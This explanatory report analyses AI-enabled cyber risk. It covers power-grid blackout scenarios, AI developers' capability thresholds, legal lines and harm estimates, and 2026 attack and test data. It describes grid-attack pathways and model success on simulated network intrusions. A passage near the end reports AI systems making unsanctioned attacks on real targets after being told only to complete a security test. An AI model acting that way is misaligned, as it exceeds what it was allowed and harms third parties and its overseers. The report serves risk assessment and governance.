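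The exact factor depends on the figures used. ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid* puts the number of people affected by the 2015 attack at 250,000, which would lower the factor to about 11,000. It also mentions a similar attack on Ukraine in 2016. The attack on Poland in December 2025 failed.

A more recent case might narrow the gap. Fortune (2026) reported that the United States hacked Venezuela's grid to turn off the lights on 3 January 2026. If, hypothetically, three million people lost power for a whole day, the $100 billion blackout would be about 230 times larger than this one, rather than 10,000 times larger.

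Past attacks also show only what attackers chose to do, and Russia may have held back in 2015. The gap is good evidence that nobody has tried an attack on this scale, but weaker evidence that nobody could carry one out.

### Two pathways, and many targets in both

Van der Merwe analyses two ways to cause such a blackout. In the first, the attacker physically damages critical equipment, so the power stays off even after operators regain control of their computers. Some of this equipment is hard to replace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that new transformers can take years to arrive.

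In the second, the attacker triggers a cascading blackout, in which failing parts of the grid overload others, and then keeps operators from restoring power. The attacker has to do both, because a blackout that operators ended within a day would cause far less than $100 billion in damage at van der Merwe's implied cost.

In both pathways, the limit appears to be the attacker's capacity to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. Neither has a single narrow technical bottleneck. A worm, by contrast, can use one elite exploit against millions of similar computers.

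The American grid has no such uniformity. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* counts more than 7,000 power plants in the continental United States, spread across three independent grids. Johns Hopkins APL's *Surfing the Wave* (2025) points out that as generation becomes more dispersed, an attacker has to disrupt more targets. But a senior American energy official said that the grid's expansion gives adversaries more places to attack, according to McDonnell's *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (2026). Both can be right, since more sites give attackers more ways to cause a local outage but also make a national one harder to cause.

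The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, likewise says that a successful attack on grid operations would take months of planning, significant resources and a team with broad expertise. Software can be a small part of the cost of such an operation. Halstead and Righetti estimate that Stuxnet's malware cost millions to tens of millions of dollars to develop, out of $1–2 billion for the whole operation. Even if the malware cost $50 million, AI that wrote it for free would have saved at most 5% of the total.

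Staying hidden also gets harder as the number of targets grows. As a hypothetical example, suppose an attacker must go undetected at every site for six months, and defenders have a 1% chance each month of discovering the intrusion at each site. The attacker's chance of remaining hidden is 94% with one site, 55% with ten and 0.2% with 100.

This example assumes that one discovery would ruin the whole operation, which may overstate the attacker's difficulty. Utilities might not share what they find, or the attacker might use different tools at each site. The Volt Typhoon hackers kept access to some American networks for years. But using different tools at each site would take more people and more skills.

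### Why the scenario should not have its own trigger

A capability threshold is useful if crossing it shows that a model has become significantly more dangerous and that new safeguards are justified. Van der Merwe argues that the $100 billion grid attack is a poor threshold by this standard, for reasons that depend on who the attacker is.

AI that let lower-skilled attackers black out much of the country would probably pose more serious risks in other domains. For example, a system that could coordinate skilled intrusions at a hundred power companies could presumably do the same at a hundred banks or hospitals. A developer that waited for evidence of danger to the grid before adding safeguards would therefore be adding them late.

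The strongest states, by contrast, may already be able to carry out the attack. It is unclear how making it easier for them would affect risk, since outside active conflict they have good reason to fear retaliation or escalation. In the terms of GovAI's worm model, AI mainly changes capability, but these states are limited by willingness.

The invented figures below show how much this matters. Each row multiplies the increase in capability by the yearly chance that the attacker is willing and by $100 billion.

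| Attacker | Chance of being willing | Capability without AI | Capability with AI | Added yearly chance of attack | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state in peacetime | 0.1% | 80% | 100% | 0.02% | $20 million |
| Leading state at war | 10% | 80% | 100% | 2% | $2 billion |
| Reckless small group | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0.5% | $500 million |

The AI system helps the leading state equally in the first two rows, but the added harm is a hundred times greater in wartime. No test of a model could show this difference. An analyst who ignored deterrence and assumed every capable state was willing to attack would estimate the first row's added harm at $20 billion a year.

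### Why $10 billion may be a better level

Van der Merwe thinks grid attacks that cause $10 billion in damage are qualitatively easier to carry out than catastrophic ones, and may provide more useful thresholds for safeguards. At $143 per person per day, such an attack would mean a week without power for 10 million people, or about 17 hours for 100 million. Fewer sites would have to fail than in a catastrophe, or the damage could reach $10 billion even if operators restored power much sooner.

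Deterrence is probably weaker at this level too. Murray and colleagues describe SaferAI's scenario, in which a state wants to be able to cut off about a million customers during a crisis. It aims to cause billions of dollars in losses, but not enough damage to make retaliation certain. A $10 billion attack would need to be only ten times as likely as a $100 billion one to match its expected harm.

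The lower threshold could also give developers an earlier warning, when AI had begun to help with coordination but could not yet manage an attack on a national scale. However, the two thresholds may differ less in the number of targets required than in dollars. In a second Lloyd's scenario, also reported in Fortune (2015), hackers disabled twice as many generators and the cost rose more than fourfold, to $1 trillion. If damage always grew that fast, an attack costing a tenth as much would still need about a third as many targets.

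A $10 billion attack would also be about 1,400 times larger than the Ukrainian one in person-hours, so it is a high threshold. And there is little expert agreement on which to base a threshold. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University asked 18 grid security specialists about the likelihood and impact of four kinds of attack, and their answers on both varied widely.

### War, recklessness and AI agents

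Nobody appears to have published a detailed reply to van der Merwe's report yet, but other work suggests where the argument could fail.

War removes much of the restraint on states, and van der Merwe's claim about deterrence explicitly excludes active conflict. Briefly's *Energy infrastructure cyberattacks are suddenly in fashion* (2026) reports that the attack on Venezuela was part of the American operation to seize President Maduro. A leading state was therefore willing to attack a grid during a military operation, at least against a much weaker opponent. The attack doesn't refute the other half of the argument, because a state that already has the capacity doesn't need AI's help.

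The argument is harder to apply to less capable states, such as Iran and North Korea. They have far more resources than a criminal gang but may lack the capacity for a $100 billion attack, so AI could make a real difference to them during a war. It is less obvious for these states than for amateurs that AI able to help them would already pose worse risks elsewhere.

Deterrence also requires the victim to know whom to blame. The AI Safety Newsletter reports that an attack shut down a British power plant for four days in July 2026. The press blamed hackers linked to Iran, but according to the security writer O'Neill, British officials had not formally attributed the attack. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI described the disruption as localized. An attacker might expect to escape punishment for an outage of this size. Counting on that would be much riskier after cutting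 power to 100 million people, because the victim would investigate with all its resources and might retaliate on incomplete evidence.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) suggests that terrorists and other non-state groups may be more willing to attack infrastructure because they are less accountable or less afraid of retaliation. For attackers who are not deterred, the only argument left against a separate trigger is that other dangers would appear first. Even if that is true, safeguards against those dangers might not protect the grid. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons does nothing to stop a cyberattack, though restrictions on developing exploits would help against both worms and some grid attacks.

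Deterrence does not prevent accidents either. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that more attacks could make an accidental catastrophe more likely. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, gave Axios the example of a state losing control of an AI agent and causing an outage.

AI agents also give reason to doubt that coordination will remain scarce. In a November 2026 assessment, the US Government Accountability Office described an emerging trend in which attackers use agents to carry out several stages of an attack with minimal human input. It also described a low-skilled attacker who used commercial AI services in a widespread campaign. That campaign relied on stolen login details and weak passwords, so it is evidence that AI can help one person reach many easy targets, but coordinating different skills against well-defended power companies is much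 harder.

But agents could change the odds without matching a large state team in every respect. In the invented example of 100 sites, halving the monthly chance of discovery to 0.5% raises the chance of staying hidden from 0.2% to about 5%.

If agents became good enough to run the whole operation, van der Merwe's main point would still hold, because they could also run hundreds of other attacks. The argument's weak point is timing, because a lower threshold gives useful warning only if some time passes before AI reaches the higher one. If a single new model crossed both, developers would need to have the stronger safeguards ready beforehand.

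### Severe, but a poor subject for a dedicated test

The Lloyd's scenario shows that the same attack can rank very differently on different measures. Fortune gives the scenario's benchmark return period as 1 in 200 years, which implies expected harm of about $1.2 billion a year ($243 billion ÷ 200) if taken literally. That would be a large baseline for a single scenario, but it doesn't measure how much harm AI would add. The return period may also be a planning convention rather than a forecast, because insurers commonly use 1-in-200-year losses to decide how much capital to hold.

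Elite exploits seem to be the main bottleneck for worms, so a test for them has a clear connection to harm. A grid test would have to cover many skills, and success at any one of them would reveal little about the chance of a national blackout. Developers would learn more from a general test of whether AI agents can coordinate long operations against several targets. The result would be relevant to espionage and ransomware as well as the grid.

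Van der Merwe still considers the $100 billion scenario useful for understanding the wider range of risks to infrastructure, including less damaging attacks. Governments can also use it to plan for recovery, whatever part AI plays. Such planning could address a problem that CSIS identifies in the US, where the cybersecurity agency CISA coordinates the national response to a major cyberattack but has no clear authority to direct other government bodies during the crisis.

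## How developers and lawmakers decide which cyber threats count

Van der Merwe's argument about the power grid concerns capability thresholds, the levels of AI ability at which a developer commits to extra safeguards. Each developer writes its own thresholds, so its view of which attacks matter determines what it tests for and when it holds a model back. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have also set requirements. Most of these thresholds and requirements concern sudden, very destructive attacks, and few cover the frauds that cause the largest reported losses.

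The industry body Frontier Model Forum advises companies to write detailed threat scenarios and look for the bottlenecks where AI would help an attacker. A company then needs a test for the relevant ability, a score that counts as dangerous, and safeguards to add when a model reaches that score. An attack type can be left out at any of these steps. For example, a company could leave out phishing because it has no test of deception.

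### OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria that a risk must meet before the company tracks it closely:

- Plausible: there is a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can follow the abilities that lead to the harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
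- Net new: attackers could not cause the same harm, on that scale or at that cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI applies these criteria to cybersecurity as a whole, not to separate attack types. A destructive worm would meet most of them, but GovAI's rough upper limit for its damage is $150 billion, slightly below the criterion of "hundreds of billions". Business email fraud would meet fewer because it was common before 2021 and its losses build up over months, which gives banks, police and AI companies time to react.

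The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that gradual harm is less worrying because people will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse happens. A company that runs the model on its own servers can then withdraw it. This argument doesn't work for models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

OpenAI has two cyber thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. At this level, OpenAI is concerned that a much larger volume of familiar attacks could upset the balance between attack and defence.

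OpenAI classes a model as "Critical" if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI reasons that a lone attacker could use such a model to cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, and that novel attacks are unpredictable.

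A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified those safeguards.

The same commentary calls the High threshold vague and objects that it depends on automation, since AI might make human hackers far more effective before it can replace them. OpenAI's wording is a little broader, because it gives automation as an example of removing bottlenecks, but it doesn't specify how much help to a human hacker would meet the threshold.

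OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its *Path to Astra* (2026) still used the same two conditions in September, when the company first rated a model Critical. The paper also required protection against a model that attacks other systems without a malicious user involved, a threat that none of the rankings covers.

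### What the four companies single out

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2025 cyber thresholds of Meta and other developers. The table combines that comparison with later changes at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

| Company | Attacks it singles out | Capability or outcome? | Reason it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated attacks on defended targets, exploitation of unknown flaws | Capability | More attacks could favour attackers, and novel ones could be catastrophic |
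| Google DeepMind | "High impact" attacks, without naming types | Outcome: additional expected harm "at severe scale" | The most critical threats need the strictest rules |
| Meta | Breaking into a well-protected company, exploiting unknown flaws before a repair, large-scale fraud | Outcome, with the abilities that would enable it | Outcomes make thresholds more precise and durable |
| Anthropic | None in its scaling policy since February 2026 | Neither (previously a capability) | Its earlier text said the right threshold and safeguards were unclear |

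Meta's 2025 framework is the only one of the four that names fraud as an outcome to prevent. In its scenario, an AI system runs a long scam from start to finish, including winning the victim's trust and moving the money, for much less than criminals charge for such services. This closely resembles the investment fraud that causes the largest losses in the FBI's figures.

Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to describing added harm, because it refers to the expected harm the model would add compared with a world without generative AI. But it doesn't give a figure for "severe". Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance.

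Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, keeps cyber as one of three misuse areas and adds "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards once a risk becomes significant but before it is critical. An earlier level like this could do what van der Merwe intended with his suggested threshold for $10 billion grid attacks.

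Anthropic's policy used to mention AI that could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks, but it put off setting a threshold. Version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026. Anterola and colleagues report the change and say Anthropic never resolved the threshold question, but give no reason for the removal. They add that Anthropic still tests for cyber abilities, but its policy includes no commitment that a given result will trigger safeguards.

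Jackson and colleagues contrast two models from April 2026. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and added safeguards, while Anthropic's stronger Claude Mythos Preview did not trigger any requirements under Anthropic's scaling policy. This shows a gap in the written commitments, although Anthropic did choose not to release Mythos publicly without strong cyber safeguards. Because that choice was discretionary, outsiders can't check it against a promise made beforehand. Jackson and colleagues also mention a separate Anthropic compliance document with risk tiers for cyber offence.

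### Vague words and shifting baselines

Jackson and colleagues criticise words such as "meaningful" and "significant", which a company can interpret as it likes. A few developers have used numbers. Magic, an AI coding company, set its threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. OpenAI's 2023 draft used a doubling of an operator's productivity on key tasks as a proposed threshold, but OpenAI dropped it from later versions.

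They also object to comparing each new model with the AI already available. If each of five successive models increased an attack type's expected harm by 20%, every release might look tolerable, but together they would raise the harm to about 2.5 times its original level. OpenAI's "net new" criterion avoids this problem by using the tools of 2021 as the baseline.

Their third objection is that companies concentrate on novel and extreme attacks and may miss gradual changes in common ones. This focus is partly deliberate. OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get enough attention, and that its other safety measures cover lesser harms.

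### The legal lines

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act concern catastrophic risks, which Anterola and colleagues summarise as contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The Californian figure applies to a single incident. SB 53 penalises developers that don't follow their own frameworks but sets no shared capability threshold, so companies still have a lot of freedom to decide which abilities to test.

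OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. It covers foreseeable risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the hundreds of billions of dollars in the older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and goes beyond the law in some respects.

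The governance framework defines cyber offence as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical systems. AI could do this by making attacks possible for more people or by increasing their impact. The definition itself contains no dollar figure. The framework has a separate category for harmful manipulation, whose examples are influence operations and election interference. Ordinary scams don't clearly belong in either category.

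### Why a per-incident line favours rare disasters

In the FBI's figures for 2025, the average reported loss was about $120,000 for both investment fraud and business email compromise. If AI caused 100,000 more frauds of that size each year, the added annual harm would be $12 billion. But none would reach the $1 billion threshold unless a regulator treated more than 8,000 of them as one incident.

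If AI raised the yearly chance of a worm that does $10 billion in damage by one percentage point, it would add $100 million a year in expected harm, less than a hundredth as much as the fraud. But the worm's damage would be ten times the threshold.

The worm calls for prompt safeguards because its victims would all need help at the same time, and the damage might be over before the developer could react. Fraud is a continuing problem that police and banks already deal with, but $12 billion of it still matters. A developer that tested only for what the law calls catastrophic could miss most of the harm its model adds.

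### Turning company wording into dollars

Anterola and colleagues try to put the companies' different thresholds on one scale by estimating how much expected harm they imply. They start with GovAI's figure of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime and divide it among ten attack pathways. They then estimate the added harm if anyone could use a model as capable as Mythos Preview through a public interface:

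added harm = extra attempts × chance that an extra attempt succeeds × damage per success

The estimate for phishing that steals account details is based on an assumed 80 million attempts a year without AI and 20% more with it. If 12% of the extra 16 million succeed and each costs the victim $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion a year. The table shows all ten pathways, from the least to the most sophisticated attackers.

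| Pathway | Baseline harm | Extra attempts | Chance of success | Damage per success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for account details | $80B | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2B |
| Common malware | $40B | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2B |
| Business email fraud | $85B | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15B |
| Ransomware, smaller firms | $55B | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25B |
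| Ransomware, large firms | $100B | 5,000 | 60% | $4M | $12B |
| Data theft, large firms | $50B | 2,500 | 60% | $4M | $6B |
| Unknown flaws, well-defended targets | $25B | 125 | 1% | $50M | $0.06B |
| Attacks through software suppliers | $35B | 35 | 1% | $500M | $0.18B |
| Disruption of infrastructure | $18B | 1.2 | 0.2% | $3B | $0.007B |
| National-scale compromise | $12B | 0.24 | 0.1% | $10B | $0.002B |
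| Total | $500B | | | | $67.9B |

Only the last two pathways involve at least $1 billion in damage per success. Together they account for about $10 million of the $67.9 billion, or 0.014%, so by the paper's numbers, a rule that counted only billion-dollar incidents would ignore almost all the added harm. Anterola and colleagues compare their yearly total with SB 53's $1 billion threshold, but only as a reference point. They explain that the total doesn't mean the threshold has been crossed.

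The order of the pathways also depends on which attacks the formula counts. It includes only extra attempts and leaves out any benefit AI gives to attackers who would have been active anyway. If those attackers achieved the same higher success rates, the added harm from the first six pathways would rise from about $68 billion to $164 billion. Ransomware against smaller firms would overtake phishing, at $35.8 billion compared with $35.2 billion.

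### Adjusting for how a developer releases the model

Anterola and colleagues then multiply the added harm by a factor for each form of release. The factor depends on how many attackers can get access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how fast they can use it and how often they avoid detection. It also includes an allowance for leaks.

| Form of release | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
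|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | 2 | $135.8B |
| Public access through the developer's servers | 1 | $67.9B |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3B |
| Access for vetted users | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32B |
| Use inside the company only | Almost 0 | Under $0.01B |

The multiplier for vetted access is lowest for amateurs, who would rarely pass an identity check, and highest for states, which could pose as legitimate customers. To bring $67.9 billion below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. Anterola and colleagues treat this as a target for auditors and don't claim that any existing system meets it.

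### How much rests on assumption

Anterola and colleagues say the success rates, attack volumes and release multipliers are their own assumptions. They chose the baseline figures so that the ten pathways would add up to $500 billion. The large share from phishing and other common crimes therefore results from how they built the model and is not a finding.

Some of the assumptions conflict with the historical record. The baseline includes about six successful $3 billion attacks on infrastructure and more than one $10 billion national compromise a year, although attacks as costly as NotPetya (about $10 billion) have been extremely rare.

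The 60% success rate against large firms comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which Mythos Preview completed in six of ten attempts. The paper borrows the chances of success for each step from SaferAI's ransomware model, and multiplying them gives only 8.4%. The paper acknowledges this sevenfold gap. Using the lower figure would cut the added harm from the two large-firm pathways from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

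The model also leaves out the benefits of AI used in defence. If defences removed 75% of the added harm from the first four pathways, the total would fall to $30.7 billion, still far above $1 billion. The researchers are therefore more confident in their conclusion about public access than in any of the dollar figures.

Their proposed minimum threshold doesn't depend on this calculation. A model would trigger stronger safeguards if it completed the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (units of text that the model processes). This means the lower end of a confidence interval must be above zero, a requirement meant to keep one lucky run from deciding the result. The requirement doesn't prevent this, because a single success always puts the lower end of their chosen type of interval above zero. For example, one success in ten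 attempts gives a lower limit of about 0.25%.

The threshold is also only loosely connected to the estimated harm. Under that estimate, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion a year in harm, nearly all from common crimes. The threshold could identify a new ability to break into company networks, but it would be a poor way to detect fraud risk.

### Thresholds based on probabilities

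Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to set thresholds instead. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, called nodes, connected by arrows. Each node has several possible states and a probability for each. An arrow means that one variable affects the probabilities of another. New evidence about one node changes the estimates for the others.

Their sample threshold concerns AI that changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can respond, or that causes a rapid or dramatic shift in threats. They admit that this wording has some of the vagueness they criticise. The network is meant to fix this by breaking the threshold down into things researchers can measure. A final node could then give a probability for each risk level (low, medium, high or intolerable) instead of a yes or no.

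Their worked example is phishing. The nodes cover realistic messages, research on victims, automation and the number of attacks, as well as defences such as email filters. They cite a study in which an automated AI system got 54% of recipients to click, about the same as human experts and far more than the 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms.

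They also note that recorded phishing attacks roughly quadrupled, from 274,681 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1,130,393 in the second quarter of 2025. This is weaker evidence about AI, because the count doesn't show how many attackers used it.

The example network ends with whether an employee opens a malicious email. Jackson and colleagues don't calculate a probability for this, but a simplified version with partly invented numbers shows how the method works. Suppose AI writes half of all phishing messages. A filter misses 5% of ordinary messages and 10% of AI-written ones, and employees fall for 12% and 54% of those they receive. The chance that a message succeeds is then:

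(0.5 × 0.05 × 0.12) + (0.5 × 0.10 × 0.54) = 3%

If new evidence showed that AI wrote 90% of the messages, the figure would rise to 4.9%. If a better filter then missed only 2% of the AI-written messages, it would fall to about 1%. An analyst can also work backwards from a successful message to the chance that AI wrote it, which is 90% in the original case. A developer could use the same calculations to find which change in AI or defence would do most to push the risk over a threshold.

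Jackson and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks to Monte Carlo sampling partly because they think sampling usually needs historical data. But SaferAI used sampling with expert estimates where data were scarce, which weakens that argument. Bayesian networks also need expert judgement, and someone has to keep both the probabilities and the arrows between variables up to date.

To help rank attack types, the phishing network would also have to extend past the opened email, with nodes for the number of messages, the chance that an opened email leads to a theft, and the amount stolen. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that even then, the network could be used to estimate a risk but not to decide how much of it society should tolerate.

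## Checking the rankings against the attacks and test results of 2026

From September 2026, British and American agencies described a wave of break-ins that attackers ran largely with AI agents. SaferAI's models had ranked amateur phishing first and GovAI had ranked worms first, so the type that grew doesn't seem to have been first in either ranking. But there isn't enough evidence to be sure. No agency has published a count of AI-assisted attacks by type, the FBI has not yet reported fraud losses for 2026, and a few months without a destructive worm are weak evidence about how likely one is.

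### What the agencies counted

Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used AI-driven software designed for authorised security tests, and ran it on cheap downloadable models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, the software probed organisations' internet-facing systems in quick succession. Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network. The NCSC based its account on incidents that organisations had reported. It named the software but did not publish the number of attacks or the size of the rise.

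On 5 December, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) of AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organisations worldwide, in several critical infrastructure sectors. "Super intelligence" is the American government's current term for AI. The FBI based the warning on reports it received and its own investigations. Investigators recognise AI mainly by the speed of an attack and by traces of known tools.

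The attacks the FBI describes in this warning run from reconnaissance to copying data out, which is closer to data theft or espionage than to sabotage such as a power cut. The FBI includes government and law enforcement among the infrastructure sectors, so the infrastructure label is not evidence of sabotage. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the FBI did not identify the agencies targeted or the attackers. The American cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, so the number of attacks is unclear.

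According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate therefore rose more than sevenfold. AI's part in this rise is much less certain, because many of the attackers are only suspected of using it. The number of reports can also exceed the number of attacks, since a single break-in at a supplier that holds data for 300 companies may lead to 300 reports.

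### More attacks or better ones

The agencies agree that AI has so far made familiar attacks faster and cheaper. The NCSC found that every weakness the attackers exploited was old, and that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. CISA also thinks AI agents have changed the speed and scale of attacks but not the tactics, according to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026). The security company Sophos (2026) describes the evidence of entirely new attack types as "limited rather than absent".

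This partly contradicts SaferAI's simulated experts, who expected the risk of detection to limit the number of attempts. They were right that such attacks are easy to detect, since the NCSC calls the AI-run ones noisy. But attackers went ahead, perhaps because attempts now take so little effort that failure hardly matters.

The NCSC's forecast for the period to 2027 has a mixed record. The NCSC predicted that AI would very probably have its most significant effect by helping with finding and exploiting software flaws. AI now finds far more of them. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the project behind the core of the Linux operating system had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

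As of 3 November, however, British experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The rise the NCSC announced three weeks later consisted of attacks on old weaknesses. Finding new flaws may so far have helped defenders more than attackers, or attackers may be exploiting those flaws unnoticed.

### Fraud or break-ins

None of these warnings measures fraud. The NCSC and CISA help organisations with break-ins, whereas scam victims are more likely to call a bank or the police. In the 2025 complaints to the FBI, by contrast, investment fraud accounted for most of the losses linked to AI.

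Anthropic's records of how people misuse its models suggest a move away from phishing, but SaferAI's ranking of phishing in first place remains untested. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that the use of AI to improve phishing messages fell by 8.6% and concludes that attackers have moved on to more useful applications. However, writing an email is now so easy that criminals may do it with a free model, where Anthropic can't see it. And if the 8.6% is a fall in phishing's share of all misuse, the number of phishing cases still rose as long as total misuse grew by more than about 9%.

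The ranking of worms is even harder to check. Neither the NCSC's warning nor the FBI's describes a worm that destroyed data. But even with Elite Exploit Uplift, the median expert in GovAI's survey put the chance of a $10 billion worm at 41% a year, so most years would pass without one.

### Weak attackers or states

Before the autumn, Britain's NCSC was handling about four nationally significant incidents a week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). The rate had changed little since the previous October, but foreign governments were now behind most of the incidents. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC managed 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations between January and May 2026, and traced three quarters of the past year's attacks on such infrastructure to hostile states. None of these figures is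 broken down by whether the attack used AI. The NCSC also concentrates on nationally significant incidents, so it will see more of the attacks by states than of those by amateurs.

The autumn attacks look more within the reach of ordinary attackers, because the tools are cheap and widely available. But the FBI has found both criminals and state-sponsored groups using the most prominent tool.

The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports costs from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). A long run against a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download. An amateur with $1,000, the most an OC1 operation can spend, could pay for about 12 runs with Opus or 840 with DeepSeek. Many of those runs would fail, and downloadable models were about seven months behind the best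 closed ones on this test.

Some attacks in 2026 had no human attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) cites incidents in which AI systems attacked real targets when they had only been instructed to complete a cybersecurity test. In AISI's own simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. SaferAI's and GovAI's formulas start from people or groups who want to attack, so these formulas can't represent such attacks.

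### Which attacks get into the data

An AI-assisted attack appears in incident data only if somebody notices it, reports it and can tell that the attacker used AI. These invented figures show how much that can distort a ranking.

| Attack type | AI-assisted attacks | Noticed | Reported, if noticed | Traced to AI, if reported | Recorded as AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated break-ins | 1,000 | 80% | 50% | 60% | 240 |
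| Phishing fraud | 20,000 | 90% | 10% | 5% | 90 |
| Espionage | 200 | 10% | 50% | 20% | 2 |

Phishing fraud is 20 times as common as automated break-ins, but break-ins make up most of the recorded attacks involving AI. Investigators can recognise the traces a noisy AI agent leaves, but they can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a well-written email. They may also miss careful spies for years.

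Trends in reported attacks can also be misleading. On 13 November and again on 5 December, the FBI told organisations how to recognise AI-run attacks, so reports may rise even if attacks don't. The NCSC considers it possible that attackers will switch to tools that are harder to detect, in which case reports could fall while attacks increase.

Reporting also differs between countries. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements in areas such as reporting AI incidents and sharing information about near misses.

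AI companies can observe only the attackers who use their models. Anthropic found that the most dangerous users stood out by the techniques they asked about. It expects this signal to weaken as attackers build software that lets a model link the stages of an attack by itself. Investigators may also find it harder to tell who did what. Sperisen and colleagues observed one AI model saving time and money by building on a different model's progress against a target.

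### AISI's simulated networks

Tests avoid these reporting biases because the researchers choose the target and see every attempt. Anterola and colleagues based their estimate partly on The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a small network with weak defences. No model had completed it until April 2026, when AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had succeeded in three of ten attempts. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version did better on The Last Ones and also completed three of ten attempts on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten. The Cooling Tower result is some evidence that AI can help more with sabotage than it could when SaferAI ran its simulations.

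In December, AISI published results for Zero Energy, its hardest network so far. It imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and AISI did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run without human help. The table combines the number of runs from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) with the times and costs from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

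| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in 12 runs don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra would always succeed, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would also succeed in all 12 about one time in 20.

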